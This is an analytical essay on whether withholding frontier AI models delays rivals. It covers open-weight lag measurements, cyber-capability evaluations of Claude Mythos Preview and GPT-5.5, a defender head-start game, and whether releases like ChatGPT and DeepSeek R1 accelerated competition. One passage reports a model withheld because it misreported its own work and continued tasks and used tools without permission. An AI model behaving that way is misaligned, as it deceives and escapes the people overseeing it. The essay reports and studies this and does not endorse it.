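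How long scientists can hold back seems to depend on how much they give up by doing so. Biologists completely stopped some experiments for seven months, then negotiated a way to resume most of them. Influenza researchers paused experiments for a year but refused to forgo publishing their papers. Scientists have proposed a permanent stop only for mirror life, and they believe they can get nearly everything they want without creating it.

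Frontier AI has some of the features that helped in biology. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, and training one costs far more than the horsepox project did. Their staff often know one another and move between companies. A public release is impossible to hide, although training a model and using it internally are much easier to conceal than a published experiment. But once someone publishes the weights, the small number of companies and the high cost of training are no longer much of a barrier.

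AI companies have a financial incentive against restraint because they depend on investors and customers who want better models, whereas Berg's colleagues depended on agencies that could attach safety rules to a grant. Stopping would also mean giving up large revenues and many uses in medicine, science and ordinary work. Mirror life is a poor precedent for a general halt to AI, but a better one for a narrow limit on a particular ability, such as help with making pathogens, if a developer can remove that ability and keep most of what its customers pay for.

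### Whether publishing helps the defenders

People who publish dangerous work often say that defenders need to see it too. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this is truer in some fields than in others. Software makers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send out the fix automatically, so publishing the flaw after warning the maker privately usually helps defenders. Publishing how to make a virus that has no vaccine helps them much less. Nuclear weapons are a worse case still, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build better shelters.

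They thought AI favoured defenders less than software did, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing a significant fraction of AI research would do security more harm than good. They did not weigh benefits outside security, such as economic growth and scientific progress.

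They were writing about the text generators of 2019, but some of today's most worrying models find flaws in software, where defenders can do best. That favours openness less than it may seem, because a published model, unlike a single published flaw, can keep revealing new flaws, and hospitals that take months to install repairs will fall behind. A general-purpose model may also help with viruses and impersonation, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot release only the part that helps defenders.

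The inevitability argument also came up in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, and that withholding the model was therefore futile. Their copy proved that two capable students could do it, but not that anyone malicious had been about to. Like the horsepox paper, it also spared others the effort of finding out whether the work could be done.

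Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?", and should not appeal to the likelihood that another group will soon publish. They do count the chance that attackers will discover the same thing independently, since no agreement among researchers could prevent that. This distinction works well where researchers can agree on a common rule, as they did at Asilomar. It is harder to apply when a known rival has refused every such rule and will publish next week. Ignoring that rival would then give a wrong estimate of what holding back achieves, even if it gives the right answer about what the field should do.

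## How quickly rivals match an AI model

AI companies have been withholding language models since 2019, and other developers have usually published similar ones later, so it is possible to measure how long a replacement takes. The dates are still debatable, because a rival may match a model on one task but not another, or build an equal model and decide not to publish it.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. The two students at Brown University published their copy on 22 August, just over six months after the announcement, and said it cost about $50,000. If their copy was as good as they believed, OpenAI achieved very little by withholding the full model for another eleven weeks.

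In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built his own copy of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, and his version turned out to be weaker than the original. Anyone who based a forecast on who was trying to copy GPT-2 would have predicted a release about seven weeks before one happened. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

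GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to it but kept the weights. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, Ben Cottier (2022) traced how other developers came to have similar models. The lag depends heavily on whether we count to the date a model was trained, announced or made available. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, finished training a comparable model called Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the paper, but did not announce it for another year, so it appeared to be more than eighteen months behind. Researchers who wanted the weights of such a model had to wait until May 2022, when Meta began giving approved applicants the weights of its own.

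Cottier found that the main obstacle was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of expertise. Most developers made modest changes to methods that were already public. They also relied on data sets, smaller models and software tools that others had published, which Cottier calls a "diffusion cascade". So a developer can shorten the lag without publishing its model's weights. All these developers could also read the GPT-3 paper. The lags would probably have been longer if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 secret, though we can't tell from the dates alone how much longer.

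A leak can shorten the lag far more. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network.

### How to calculate the gap between open and closed models

Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights to themselves. To find out how far an open-weight model trails them, researchers look for the first closed model that did equally well on the same tests:

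lag = release date of the open-weight model − earliest date a closed model reached the same score

The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* plots this lag for every open-weight model that beat all earlier open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores slightly lower, at 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro exceeded Kimi K2.6's score on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

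That figure is less exact than it looks. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score range of 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 had already matched it the previous August, and the lag was at least eight months. If it is at the top, no closed model had yet scored that high. This comparison somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because an error in one model's score often affects the others' too, but an average over several models is still more reliable than a single lag.

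The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. The post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's index instead of one by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and gets a noticeably different curve. *How far behind are open models*, another forum post, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles something new.

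Several groups have measured the lag in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page covers its successor, GLM-5.3.

| Who measured | What they compared | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
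| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General ability of GLM-5.2, on another index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's skill at cyberattacks | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2's skill at cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Skill at cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short, narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. A developer should therefore expect rivals to match its model sooner at helping criminals with one step of an attack than at carrying out a whole attack.

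It is unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag in general ability at three months, but *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The leading open-weight model has since changed again. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro topped Artificial Analysis's open-weight ranking on 3 December.

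These figures show how long open-weight developers took to catch up with closed models that were mostly already on sale, and whose answers they could use to train their own. If a closed developer never sold its model, open-weight developers would have less to learn from and might take longer to match it. The figures therefore don't quite measure the lag that matters for the inevitability argument.

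### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 companies access so that they could repair important software first, but it did not put the model on sale. OpenAI released its own new model, GPT-5.5, on 23 April, according to Epoch AI's data, and anyone could pay to use it.

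Several early test results made it look plausible that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. If so, the restricted release of Mythos Preview kept the ability from the public for only 16 days.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the institute's first tests of the model, including some in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI warns that its simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones, because nobody is defending them and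 the model is not penalised for setting off alarms.

Those results were for an early version of the model. AISI later tested the version Anthropic had given its partners. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that this version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. No other model, including GPT-5.5, had done so. AISI said that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its forecast that the length of cyber tasks models could handle would double every 4.7 months.

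Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explained in June why people had thought the two models were equal. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, and those two were very close. Many of the tests were also nearly saturated, with both models scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to show how far apart they were.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests, including newer and harder ones, and found that Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic gave to defenders, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. On that trend, a typical leading model would have reached GPT-5.5's level in late July and Mythos Preview's about three and a half months later, in early November. But the intervals overlap, and the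 true difference could be much smaller or larger.

These tests mostly measure how well a model writes exploits, programs that take advantage of a known flaw. An attacker also has to find the flaw, and the two models were closer at this. XBOW, a security company, had ten experts test Mythos Preview. Based on a chart in The Decoder's article, Mythos Preview found about 92 per cent of the flaws and GPT-5.5 found about 88 per cent. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

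GPT-5.5 was a fairly good substitute for Mythos Preview for finding flaws, but a much worse one for exploiting them. An attacker needs both abilities, so the 16-day figure is too low.

Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, but it was only modestly better at cyber tasks. On one test of complete attacks, it succeeded 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. Two days later, Epoch AI was still discussing what would happen "if" such capabilities became widely available, which suggests that Anthropic had not opened the new model to everyone either.

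### What defenders fixed in the meantime

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws, about ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models of this kind did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April, and 262 per cent more in May.

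Those numbers show that defenders found many flaws during the restricted release, but the model may not be the only reason. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of free use. People who suddenly spend that much looking for flaws will find more of them with almost any capable model. AISLE, a start-up, says that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so this is suggestive at best.

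Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provides a better test because its maintainers had already checked its code with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

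Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This saves a lot of work for the people who check each report.

If that is right, the restricted release looks less valuable to defenders, who could have done much of the same work with models already on sale if somebody had paid for it. Anthropic's money may have helped them as much as its model did. But withholding the model looks better, because it mainly hindered attackers, who could not use it to write exploits, the ability in which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead.

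### Why a head start helps in theory

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) models the choice Anthropic had faced. A laboratory with a new AI model can publish it, keep it from everyone (an embargo), or give it to defenders some weeks before everyone else. Defenders then race to fix the flaws in a piece of software before attackers exploit them.

The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backwards from the repair once the defender has shipped it. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it uses. A step with a 0.25 chance of success, for example, takes four weeks on average.

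In the mathematical model, an attacker using Claude Opus 4.6 has a 0.22 chance each week of finding a flaw and then a 0.14 chance each week of turning it into an exploit. The two steps together take an average of 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks. With Mythos Preview, the chances rise to 0.31 and 0.26, and the average falls to 7.1 weeks. The other column of the table shows the defender's average, calculated the same way with a week added for shipping.

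| Who gets Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a repair after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Without the new model, attackers are a week and a half ahead of defenders. Giving it to everyone speeds up both sides, but attackers gain more and their lead doubles to about three weeks. Defenders are ahead only when they alone have the model. Even then, users take another nine weeks to install the repair, so some are still exposed when the exploit arrives.

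The full model also counts the damage from attacks and what the laboratory loses by waiting. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for a case with two flaws is 24 weeks, which lowers attacks from 0.34 a week under immediate publication to 0.27.

### How far to trust the release model

Landolt and colleagues got the weekly chances from GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, not from observing real attackers. They prompted it to play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and to give estimates in each role based on the results of various tests. They then varied the estimates at random, according to how much the five experts' estimates differed, and solved the game again 150 times for each of four pairs of older and newer models. Giving defenders a head start was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of the runs, depending on the pair.

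One language model played all five characters, so they will share its mistakes, and their disagreement probably understates how uncertain the estimates are. Their evidence also included AISI's first evaluation, which tested the weaker version of Mythos Preview.

Better estimates might not change the ranking, though, because much of it follows from how the game works. Defenders can hardly do worse when attackers have an older model than when they have a new one. Landolt and colleagues similarly write that the estimates affect the size of the protective gap but not whether it protects. The length of the head start is much less certain. It falls from 24 weeks to 12 if there is one flaw instead of two, and it depends on the cost of delay, for which there are no public data.

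The game has a more serious weakness as a test of whether withholding is futile: it includes only one laboratory, which decides how long attackers stay a generation behind. In reality, a rival can end the defenders' head start by releasing a comparable model, and Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work. If a full substitute had appeared after 16 days, most defenders in the game would not have shipped any repairs, but after five months the average defender would have had time to ship one and see users install it.

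### OpenAI's releases in the autumn

OpenAI's next large model came closer to replacing Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. OpenAI slowed development and expanded its tests, but by 4 September it had begun to release the model as GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days.

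Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, one of the harder tests that Epoch AI had used to separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. On this test at least, OpenAI had caught up with Mythos Preview within five months. Ordinary users could ask GPT-6 Astra to check code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked requests to create exploits and planned to open more advanced uses to trusted customers later. So although a rival had built the capability by September, it had not released it in the sense that the inevitability argument requires.

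Later that month, OpenAI withheld a model for a different reason. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported on 28 September that the company had confirmed it would not. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

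OpenAI had other products. It had launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models that same month, as Gangwar notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider push in the industry to slow down.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month, and Artificial Analysis ranked it just behind Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026).

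"Somebody else will release one anyway" would have been a particularly bad reason for OpenAI to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. The model's usefulness was easy to replace, since customers could buy a powerful alternative within about six weeks of the cancellation. But its dishonesty was a fault in that one model, and a competitor's model would share it only if the competitor had also failed to fix it, so OpenAI avoided harm by withholding the model. Mythos Preview was different in one respect, because its danger lay in an ability that rivals were also trying to build.

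### A rival that removed some of the danger

The inevitability argument usually assumes that the next developer will release the whole dangerous ability. But Moonshot, whose open-weight models are among the most likely substitutes for closed ones, removed material about cyberattacks from its new model's training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

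The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent on that test. The new model scored 48 points higher, and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the removal. The removal is a weak safeguard, because Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the increase and anyone with the weights can try to restore the rest by training the model on the missing material. But it shows that a developer in China, competing hard and publishing its weights, was willing to give up some performance to limit misuse. Many forecasts of what rivals will do don't allow for this.

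### How much time withholding bought

For Mythos Preview, the answer depends on which ability an attacker was missing.

| Ability | First known substitute | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | GPT-5.5, with earlier models not far behind | 16 days at most |
| Writing exploits, with a closed model | GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI blocked this for ordinary users | 5 months at most |
| Writing exploits, with open weights | Perhaps GLM-5.3, by late October | Nearly 7 months |

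The last row is the least certain. A lag of six to seven months in October puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared. But Mythos Preview was well above the trend, so GLM-5.3 may still have been weaker than Mythos Preview.

Withholding Mythos Preview therefore barely delayed people who only wanted to find flaws, but it delayed most of those who wanted a model to write exploits by about five to seven months. Some attackers will have waited less, because they stole access, bought it from intermediaries or got round a closed model's safeguards. Part of the delay came from OpenAI's decision to block exploit writing in September. If OpenAI had reasoned that Mythos Preview made such restrictions pointless, the delay would have been shorter.

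Five months can give organisations time to fix known flaws. Landolt and colleagues cite an average of about 63 days for software companies to do this. An organisation of average speed that learned of a flaw by early July could have fixed it before GPT-6 Astra came out. A slower one, like the hospital that needs 120 days, would have had to know by early May.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to closed models. The restricted release of Mythos Preview may have postponed some attacks until substitutes arrived, but the timing fits other explanations equally well, such as better tools for running many attacks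 at once. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. Many of the attackers may therefore not have needed a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

OpenAI argues in its plan for cybersecurity that AI's cyber abilities will not stay with a few American laboratories for long, and the evidence from 2026 supports that. This is a reason to make good use of the time before rivals catch up, especially since that time may become less useful. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a narrower gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. Security fixes can also help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users into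 working exploits for about $1,000 each. Attackers could therefore exploit those flaws before users received the update, even if defenders had found them first.

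## Whether particular releases sped up the competition

In the invented example of how much harm a release adds, the release did more harm than good if it led rivals to release their next models more than about five weeks earlier. Many people think ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek's R1 sped up rivals by much more than that. If they are right, a developer can do a lot of damage by going first even when a rival is close behind, as the French physicists may have done in 1939.

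### What would count as evidence

A release speeds up the competition if it makes rivals change their plans, for example by launching a model earlier, spending more on the next one, or publishing weights and methods that help everyone else. A rival doing one of these things soon after a release doesn't prove that the release caused it. The evidence is stronger if the people who made the decision say the release was the reason, and stronger still if the decision broke with what they had been doing before.

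Executives' explanations require some care, because saying that a competitor forced the company to hurry offers an excuse, and an executive who denies that the competitor had any effect may be trying to calm investors. What executives tell their own staff at the time is usually better evidence than what they tell an interviewer two years later.

Development times also help show whether a release sped up the competition. Developers need months to train a large model and years to build a data centre. A rival that launches a model three weeks after another developer's release must already have built it, so the release can only have changed the launch date. A hurried launch speeds up the race only indirectly, for example by earning money to pay for later, more capable systems.

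Charts of AI progress can't show by themselves whether a release sped up the competition. Progress may speed up after a release because chips got cheaper or a new training method spread. A release can also have an effect that no chart shows. Suppose the best models improve by ten points in the year before a release and by ten in the year after. If developers had been running short of money and would otherwise have managed only seven points in the second year, the release added three, even though the rate of progress didn't change. If rivals respond by building data centres, the results will appear two years later, mixed up with the effects of every release in between.

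### ChatGPT and the chatbot that Anthropic held back

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic had trained the first version of its own chatbot, Claude, that spring, but used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating them. It had begun to offer Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei told Time magazine in 2024 that he suspected holding back had been right, though he didn't think it was clear-cut.

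Anthropic's restraint may not have delayed the race much. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's managers had given staff about two weeks to get a chatbot out, partly because some of them feared a rival would launch one first. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI's staff had heard Anthropic was working on one. If so, Anthropic's model helped to speed up OpenAI's release even though the public couldn't use it.

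Google had also been cautious. It announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 and let small groups try it from August 2022. In December 2022, according to CNBC, managers told staff that Google had to move more carefully than a start-up because a chatbot's mistakes could damage the company's reputation. Later that month, the New York Times reported that management had declared a "code red" and that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved teams onto AI products. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March.

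Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, unveiled a chatbot for its search engine Bing the day after Google announced Bard. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", meaning Google. Google's launch of Bard followed ChatGPT within months, and reports from inside Google linked the two. The launch also reversed a policy of caution that Google had defended weeks before.

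Spending changed too. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, had data-centre revenue of between $3.6 billion and $3.9 billion a quarter in the year to January 2023, and $10.3 billion from May to July 2023. Stanford University's AI Index found that investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI companies in 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022. But private investment in AI as a whole fell that year, so some of this money had moved from other kinds of AI. Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, announced in January 2023, is also weaker evidence of ChatGPT's effect than it looks, because the press had reported talks between the two companies in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

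ChatGPT's launch probably slowed other developers in one respect, because it led companies to share less about their methods, so each had to work out more on its own. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Google's head of AI research told staff to publish their papers only once the work had gone into products. OpenAI left the size and training methods of its next model, GPT-4, out of the model's technical report, and gave competition as one reason.

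Sceptics say that ChatGPT's launch changed little because the underlying models already existed. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the launch, so the launch could not have sped up that training. On this view, progress depended on computing power, and the amount used to train the largest models had been growing about four- or fivefold a year since 2010. The best models also improved slowly at first. The table gives scores on Epoch AI's index of general ability for models relevant to this and the next few cases.

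| Model | Released | Score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 109.7 | Researchers only, then leaked |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | Closed |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | Closed |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Open |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | Closed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Closed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | Open |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Closed |
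| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.7 | Open |

On this index, nobody clearly beat GPT-4 for about a year. ChatGPT had prompted rivals to chase OpenAI, but they spent that year catching up with a model that OpenAI had trained before it released ChatGPT.

The argument about computing power is weaker than it seems, because fourfold growth soon becomes very expensive and depends on investors and boards paying for it. If they would have paid anyway, ChatGPT made little difference to the pace. But if they paid because ChatGPT had shown that hundreds of millions of people wanted such a product, growth might have slowed without ChatGPT, and its effect would not be visible in a steady trend.

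Another chatbot could have taken the place of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Google and Anthropic had chatbots, and OpenAI could have launched one with GPT-4 in March 2023. If one of these would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT brought the race forward by perhaps four months. But ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, and a more cautious launch by Google might not have had the same effect.

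ChatGPT's launch is therefore strong evidence that a release can speed up rivals' launches and attract investment, but only moderate evidence that it can make more capable models arrive sooner. The investment first had to pay for chips and data centres.

### Llama's leak and what people built with it

The leak of Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 had quick effects. Within days, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that could run the model on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford trained the smallest version to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models, and published the result as Alpaca. The project cost less than $600. Another group spent about $300 training a larger version, called Vicuna, on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT.

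Vicuna's makers asked GPT-4 to judge its answers and reported that it had about 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. But on Epoch AI's index, one Vicuna model scores 93.9 and the LLaMA model of the same size scores 99.9. The error ranges overlap, so these scores don't show that Vicuna's extra training did harm, but they are no evidence that it improved general ability. Researchers at Berkeley similarly found in May 2023 that such copies picked up ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge.

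None of this advanced the state of the art. GPT-4 came out 18 days after LLaMA and scored more than 16 points higher on the index than LLaMA's largest version. In Epoch AI's data up to the summer of 2026, every model that has since set a record on the index has had closed weights. A Google engineer warned in a memo, which leaked in May 2023, that open models would outcompete both Google and OpenAI, but this was one employee's opinion and is hard to connect to a particular decision.

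LLaMA probably helped some companies start competing. Two of the three founders of Mistral, a French AI company, had worked on LLaMA at Meta. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had roughly a ninth as many parameters as the largest LLaMA but performed about as well. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, wrote in the paper on its first language model that the design largely followed LLaMA's. It could have learned the design from Meta's published paper without the leaked weights, so Meta may have helped future competitors more by publishing its methods than the leak did.

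Llama's release is weak evidence that releases speed up the race, at least for the most capable models. There is strong evidence that it widened access, which can do harm by itself. That harm counts under the months of extra access in the formula for net added harm, not under the race.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It scored three points below o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (roughly words or parts of words) of output, compared with $60 for o1. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day because of fears about R1.

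That day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and wrote, "we will pull up some releases." Executives rarely say so plainly that a competitor's release has changed their schedule. OpenAI launched a new reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, but that launch was on schedule, since Altman had said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January.

R1 may have had more influence on what OpenAI offered. Three days after R1 came out, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. In early February, OpenAI began to show users more of the model's reasoning, as DeepSeek already did. It also charged 63 per cent less for o3-mini than for its predecessor, o1-mini. However, AI model prices had been falling quickly for two years, so OpenAI might have made a similar cut without R1.

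The clearest changes were in openness. Robin Li, who runs the Chinese search company Baidu, had long argued that closed models were better. In February 2025 Baidu said that it would publish the weights of its next main model and make its chatbot free. Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much publishing the best models could increase their adoption. At the end of January Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, but that changing this was not its highest priority. In August OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2.

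Altman told CNBC that month that Chinese open models had been a factor in the decision, though not the only one. He said that if OpenAI had published nothing, the world would mostly have built on the Chinese models. This version of the inevitability argument is fairly sound. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss scored only a point above R1, which anyone had been able to download for six months, so the release added little general ability to what was already available. However, a similar score doesn't show that the two models were equally risky at every task.

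President Trump also reacted, calling R1 a wake-up call for American industry. In April his administration began to require licences for exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but it reversed the decision in July. That month its AI plan encouraged American companies to publish open models. Even if R1 caused both policies, their effects on the race could partly cancel out, because limits on chips slow a rival while support for open models spreads the technology.

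Some of the large spending plans that people associate with R1 can't have been a response to it. Microsoft said on 3 January, before R1 came out, that it would spend about $80 billion on data centres that financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1 came out, but a project that size takes longer than a day to negotiate. Amodei argued that month that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the earlier trend, and that companies would use any savings to train smarter models.

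I see no sign in the scores that R1 sped up the frontier that spring. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, a record model released four months after o1 should have scored about 147.3. OpenAI's o3 came out then and scored 147.1. R1 is strong evidence that a release can make rivals more open, but weak evidence that it can lead them to release their most capable models sooner. Overall, I'd call R1 a moderate case of a release speeding up the competition.

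### The acceleration that began with reasoning models

The pace of AI progress changed in September 2024, four months before R1. Until then, the best score on Epoch AI's index had risen by about 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to part of the data for each of four measures of AI progress, then checking how well each curve predicted later scores. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

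The fourth measure, in which models write programs with few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI also warns that developers changed several things in the same few months. They used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, and they let models use more computing power when answering.

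OpenAI's o1-preview was the first of these models, and its release may have set off the rest. It showed rivals that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. But the effect was uneven across companies. In response to a report on Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, a contributor to the forum LessWrong looked at each company's scores separately and argued, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled too, but not until late 2025.

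Anthropic's progress sped up later than would be expected if o1-preview had spurred every competitor at once. The delay looks more like companies learning a technique at different times. Some of that learning may still have depended on OpenAI's release, but the evidence that it did is weak to moderate, because other laboratories had also been working on reasoning.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

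A much larger acceleration seemed to appear in November 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which they call pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning and other methods to make it useful. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist published this loss for the company's models, measured on its own software code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

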